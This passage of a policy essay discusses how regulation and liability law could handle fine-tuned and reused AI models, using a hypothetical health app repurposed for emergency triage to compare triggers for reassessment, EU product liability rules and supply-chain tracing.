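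That baseline also rises as stronger open-weight models are released. Suppose the strongest one scores 60 on a test and 75 is dangerous. If each new release beats the last by 2 points, the eighth scores 76, though no developer has added more than 2. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The strongest closed models don't provide a fixed baseline either. Import AI (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

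A developer could guard against this by releasing weights only if the modified model both stays below a fixed danger threshold and adds little to what is already available. Moonshot's stated aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights covers only the second condition. Under that aim, Moonshot could release a more dangerous model next year if a competitor had released one first.

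## Who should answer for reuse, and what should trigger a new assessment

Even a developer that tests its model against the worst case cannot track what every later user does with it. Someone closer to the new use may have to take responsibility, and some event has to alert them that the old risk tier no longer fits.

Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with the risks of modified models. Lawmakers could put duties on the people who modify a model, put duties on its original developer, or rely on guidance and liability law. They could also combine these approaches.

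### Duties on the people who modify models

If a small company strips the safeguards from a model, the original developer may have met all its legal obligations, and a regulator with no power over downstream modifiers could not order anyone to fix the result. Legal duties placed directly on modifiers would let the regulator order a fix and would make clear to honest modifiers what they must do. Even a light duty to register would help, because regulators know little about who modifies models.

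The main drawback is that there are so many modifiers. In early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Regulators and the few experts in safety testing would be overloaded, so assessments might get worse. Many modifiers also don't know how the original developer trained or tested the model, so it is hard for them to judge the effects of their changes.

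Small firms would struggle most. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on interviews with companies and civil society groups about the AI Act. Companies estimated that complying with a single technical standard usually takes at least 12 months, even with outside help, and Europe's standards bodies are working on about 35. The interviews also revealed reactions such as avoiding high-risk products and calculated non-compliance, though 15 interviews cannot show how common these are. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the study.

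### Duties on the original developer

Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to test how others might change its model, monitor how customers use its fine-tuning service, and turn away dangerous customers. This requirement would cover a small number of companies with money and expertise, several of which already do some of this work. If a customer starts training a hosted model on data about chemical weapons, for example, the developer can cut off the customer's access.

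Most of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. Williams and colleagues also describe how a developer barred from training on dangerous data could get around the ban by setting up a subsidiary to do it. And a developer held responsible for its customers' changes has good reason to ban fine-tuning or keep long records of what customers type. Either would hurt the many customers with harmless plans.

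### Guidance and liability law

The lightest option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm that someone else wrongly caused. Tort law can cover harms that no rule-maker foresaw. It also applies whatever the system's risk tier, as Hacker and colleagues point out. Because it takes effect only after harm occurs, it places little burden on modifiers who cause none. Guidance is quick to issue, and courts may use it to decide what counts as reasonable care.

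Modifiers can ignore guidance, though, and those with few resources probably will. An injured person who sues must show that a particular developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, but developers hold most of the evidence. Courts also take years to settle how old principles apply to new technology.

### What Williams and colleagues recommend

They recommend issuing guidance now for both original developers and those who modify their models. Lawmakers who regulate original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Duties on modifiers should come later, and only if evidence of harm justifies them.

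They also sketch who should have those duties. The original model would already have to be regulated. The modifier must also have knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or have another reason to believe the change could have made the risk unacceptable. That reason could be a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. Modifiers who met this test would register and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

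This would keep most small firms out, as intended, but it would also miss much of the accidental damage in the fine-tuning experiments. A company that trains a model on ordinary instructions and unknowingly halves its refusals has not altered the safeguards on purpose or received any warning.

Williams and colleagues found verified examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and they suggest that harm may be hard to trace to a modification. The scarcity is a reason for regulators to wait for more evidence before acting, but if harm is hard to trace, they could wait a long time for evidence that nobody is collecting.

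### Medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Williams and colleagues draw on several other industries that already regulate changes made after approval. Before selling a generic medicine, a company must show that it is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and the UK, the maker of a licensed medicine only has to notify the regulator of small changes, but needs approval for major changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

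A modifier could similarly have to show that its model still passes the original's safety tests. The comparison works less well for abilities, because a generic manufacturer wants its pill to match the original, while a company that fine-tunes a model wants to change what it does. Medicines regulators also start from a product they have approved, but most AI models have no such approval.

Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by adding fuel-saving wing tips, needs a supplemental certificate. The applicant has to show how the new part affects the whole aircraft. A similar rule for the hospital with four linked AI systems would have required someone to test the ward monitor with the new risk score. But there are far fewer aircraft designs than AI models, so aviation regulators can review each important change.

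Chemical suppliers have duties that begin before anything goes wrong. EU law requires sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives to check that each buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. A developer could similarly vet customers who fine-tune a model on its servers. It could also vet people before they download the weights, but those people could then pass copies to anyone.

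### One health app and five triggers

An assessment also needs a reclassification trigger. Suppose a small firm downloads the 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from the earlier compute examples. In March 2028 it fine-tunes the model with three passes over 20 million tokens of health questions and answers, then launches an app that gives general health advice. The firm clearly tells customers not to use the app for diagnosis or triage, and the app as sold is neither high-risk nor a medical device.

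In September an emergency clinic starts using the app to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The AI Act lists triage of emergency patients as high-risk. Nobody has changed the software since March, but the fine-tuning made the model worse at recognising heart attacks in older women.

The table shows when five possible triggers would fire. The first two are existing EU rules, and the others are invented.

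| Trigger | Rule | When it fires | Who has to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of purpose | A new purpose makes the system high-risk | September 2028 | The clinic |
| Compute | Fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute | Never | Nobody |
| Measured behaviour | The model does clearly worse on safety tests after fine-tuning | March 2028, if the tests cover the fault | The firm |
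| People affected | The clinic has used the system on 10,000 patients | End of June 2029, at 1,000 patients a month | The clinic |
| Incidents | Someone links an injury to the system | Possibly many months after September 2028 | The clinic, then the firm |

If a **change of purpose** triggers a new assessment, the duty to assess arises before the first patient is at risk and falls on the organisation that chose the new use. But if a nurse tries the app on a busy night, the clinic may not realise it has chosen a new use. The clinic also knows little about the model, and the firm need not help with an assessment because it excluded triage.

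**Compute** is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but a compute threshold can miss harmful changes. The firm's three passes took about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 83,000 times less than the one-third line for this model, so they would not trigger a new assessment. A trigger based on the amount of fine-tuning data would have a similar weakness, since fine-tuning on a small amount of data can do a lot of damage.

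**Measured behaviour** is the only trigger that could catch the fault before release. But the firm has to test for the right thing, and a firm that has ruled out triage has little reason to test how well its model ranks emergencies. Hacker and colleagues propose a lighter duty, consequence scanning, for modifications below the one-third line. The modifier would check whether its changes materially worsen the model's risks, for instance through biased new data. The firm might then notice that very few of its health questions came from older women.

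**The number of people affected** would be easy to count if the clinic kept records, but it has little to do with how badly each person could be harmed. By the time this triggers a new assessment, 10,000 patients have already been through the system. If the rule counted everyone who used the firm's app, 10,000 people asking about colds might trigger an unnecessary assessment before any clinic used the app. A headcount would also miss an image generator fine-tuned on photographs of one woman, which may harm only her.

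**Incidents** are the most convincing evidence, but they come late and can be hard to recognise. Suppose the clinic's staff used to overlook one urgent patient a month on average, and with the app they overlook two. Even before the app, about a quarter of months would have had two or more such cases by chance, so one bad month would not show that the app was at fault. After ten months, the clinic would have overlooked about 20 patients instead of 10. That increase is unlikely to be chance, but staff can detect it only if someone counted the cases both before and after the change.

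Change of purpose and measured behaviour work best together as triggers here, because the firm knows how it trained the model and the clinic knows what it uses the app for. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* for dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Based on control and foreseeability, the firm should check the effects of its fine-tuning, and the clinic should test the app on past emergency cases before relying on it. Neither can expect much from the original developer, which no longer controls the model.

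Williams and colleagues' test would probably exempt both, because the original model is too small for a regime aimed at the most powerful models and the clinic modified nothing. They designed the test for much graver risks, so it should not be the only rule for reuse.

### Approving changes in advance

If every update required a new assessment, companies would put off useful improvements. Change plans for medical devices avoid this. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. The regulator reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that stay within the plan need no further approval. A law passed in late 2022 allows the US Food and Drug Administration to approve such plans.

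Suppose a company sells an approved triage tool with a plan to retrain it every three months. The plan requires the tool to catch at least 95% of urgent cases in every age group. If an update catches 96% overall but only 91% among patients over 75, the update falls outside the plan, and the company has to seek approval or drop it. The company agreed to this limit before it had a finished update it wanted to release.

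The AI Act's rule on planned updates works similarly. Neither would have helped with the health app, because its maker had excluded triage and so could not have planned for it.

### Sorting routine updates from substantial ones

For unplanned changes, CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office publish criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. A change would probably qualify if it added functions that create or increase risks, or if it significantly affected how well the system performs or qualities such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the results.

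CERRE also sorts changes by where they happen:

| Part that changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model | Fine-tuning on different data, distillation, adding the ability to read images |
| The rest of the system | New tools or data sources, a system prompt that unlocks new abilities |
| Safeguards | Different filters or safety thresholds |
| People and responsibilities | Less human oversight, a new party in charge of monitoring |

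The last row is easy to forget because the software stays the same. A nurse who checks every ranking the app produces may catch the woman with the unusual heart attack. If the clinic later drops that check to save time, the risk rises sharply, and a trigger based only on technical changes would miss it.

The AI Office could add lists of examples that do and do not qualify, and CERRE points to two models for such lists. EU guidance on software changes in medical devices combines examples with a decision flowchart. Under draft guidance for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, the test is whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely or more serious.

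Where the threshold is set matters as much as how clear it is. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a summary of its proposals, says duties should follow meaningful changes in risk. Because a low threshold could turn ordinary users into providers, CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules as far as possible. It would be absurd to require a clinic to complete a conformity assessment because a receptionist looked up a symptom on the health app, but the same requirement looks reasonable once the app decides which patients wait.

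A clinic might prefer to fine-tune a general-purpose model itself. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that the duties on model providers do not apply to a company that uses its own model only for internal processes. This exception does not cover models with systemic risk, processes that are essential to a service for others, or uses that affect people's rights. Triage would probably not qualify because it is essential to the clinic's service to patients, and the clinic would still have to follow the rules for high-risk systems.

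### Who compensates an injured patient

The EU has also rewritten its law on faulty products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use online. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

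Under the rules, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. DataGuidance explains that an update to an AI system, or its continued learning, can also be a substantial modification.

If the app's ranking delays a patient's treatment and she suffers lasting heart damage, the firm is the most obvious manufacturer. It sells the app, so it may be liable for faults in the original model as well as faults it introduced. The original developer is not liable if it released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. A company that gives away a model as part of its business might not qualify for that exemption, because the rules can also cover products a business supplies for free.

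The clinic's position is less clear. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so a clinic that had fine-tuned the model itself would probably count. But this clinic only used the app for a purpose the firm had excluded. The EU's general guide to product rules treats an unforeseen change of purpose as substantial if it also increases the risk, and a court might apply that reasoning here. The firm would argue that its app was safe for the use it advertised. The patient could also sue the clinic for medical negligence under national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

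It is harder to determine who caused a fault in a model than in a machine. According to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*, a modifier is not liable if the damage stems from a part of the product that its changes did not affect. This rule works for a car with new brakes, but fine-tuning can slightly change every weight in a model, so there may be no unaffected part.

The firm has a copy of the original weights, so it can run the patient's details through both versions to help find the source of the fault. If the original model also ranks her too low, the fine-tuning probably did not cause it. A company that fine-tuned a hosted model, however, might find that the developer has withdrawn the original. Hacker and colleagues therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference versions of their models. If a developer had not deposited one and a modified version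 caused harm, courts would presume that the original was defective and that its developer was at fault, unless the developer proved otherwise.

Product liability covers the clinic example fairly well, but it would do little about most of the other harms from reuse described so far. It compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and lost data, but not for discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial losses by themselves. A woman whom a CV-ranking tool puts last because of her sex would therefore need to rely on discrimination law, and a customer whose insurer charges him more because of a reused lung model would need another legal claim.

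### Can anyone tell that reuse has happened?

Most of these remedies assume that someone can trace a harm to a model and its history. An incident report from the clinic would name the app but probably not the open-weight model inside it. Williams and colleagues note that news reports also leave gaps, since they usually focus on the misuse and rarely establish whether anyone had modified the model.

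Records of individual decisions would help. According to Teichmann, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. A clinic that does not realise it has a high-risk system may not keep them. Six months is also short for this kind of fault, because it could take ten months of cases to tell a real problem from bad luck.

The EU's database of high-risk systems depends on the same awareness. Hacker and colleagues suggest a separate voluntary register where companies describe how they have modified general-purpose models. Careful companies would probably sign up first, so the register would be least complete for the less careful ones, whose entries would matter most.

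Food law offers a less burdensome approach. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and whom they sold it to, so investigators can trace a contaminated ingredient back to its source and forward to its buyers. The firm could easily record which version of which model it used and which clinics bought the app. Investigators could then trace a harm back to its source even though the original developer could not list everyone who had its weights.

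Tracing a fault forward from an open model is much harder. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tried to do this for 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. Some contained files that can run hidden code on the computer that opens them. The study did not test whether the models gave harmful answers, so it shows how widely flawed models circulate but not how often fine-tuning makes a model unsafe.

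| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models found there | What used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub, a site for sharing software | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 projects |
| Fine-tuned versions | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Public apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

A mention in code does not mean that anyone suffered an attack. The model that appeared most often was one that Hugging Face provides for testing software. Of the 419 fine-tuned versions, 43 also carried a flag, but the other 376 were not necessarily safe. For one popular model that the researchers examined closely, nobody had scanned most of its 24 fine-tuned versions.

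The counts are probably too low, because Nguyen and colleagues found fine-tuned versions through labels in which uploaders name the model they started from, and uploaders can leave the label out. They also looked for common patterns in how programmers load the flagged models, and none of the patterns they found included a check on where a model came from or whether someone had altered it.

Hugging Face publishes security warnings about models, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the warnings do not reach the projects and apps that reuse those models. Unsafe behaviour would be even harder to track. Saving a model in a safer file format can remove some security flaws, but the model would still give the same bad advice about chest pain, and a file scanner would not detect it.

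Hosting platforms could do more at fairly low cost. They could require uploaders to name the original model, display that model's warnings on every version that declares it as a source, and alert the owners of those versions when someone reports a serious fault. Uploaders could still lie, and platforms would miss models never published on them, which might include the health firm's fine-tuned model.

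For private reuse, contracts may be the most practical record. CERRE suggests passing information through existing contracts, because a provider may be unable to identify every supplier further up the chain. The health firm's contract with the clinic could require the firm to name the model inside the app and the clinic to report any new medical use. The firm would then have heard about the triage in September 2028, in time to warn the clinic that the firm had never tested the app for emergencies.
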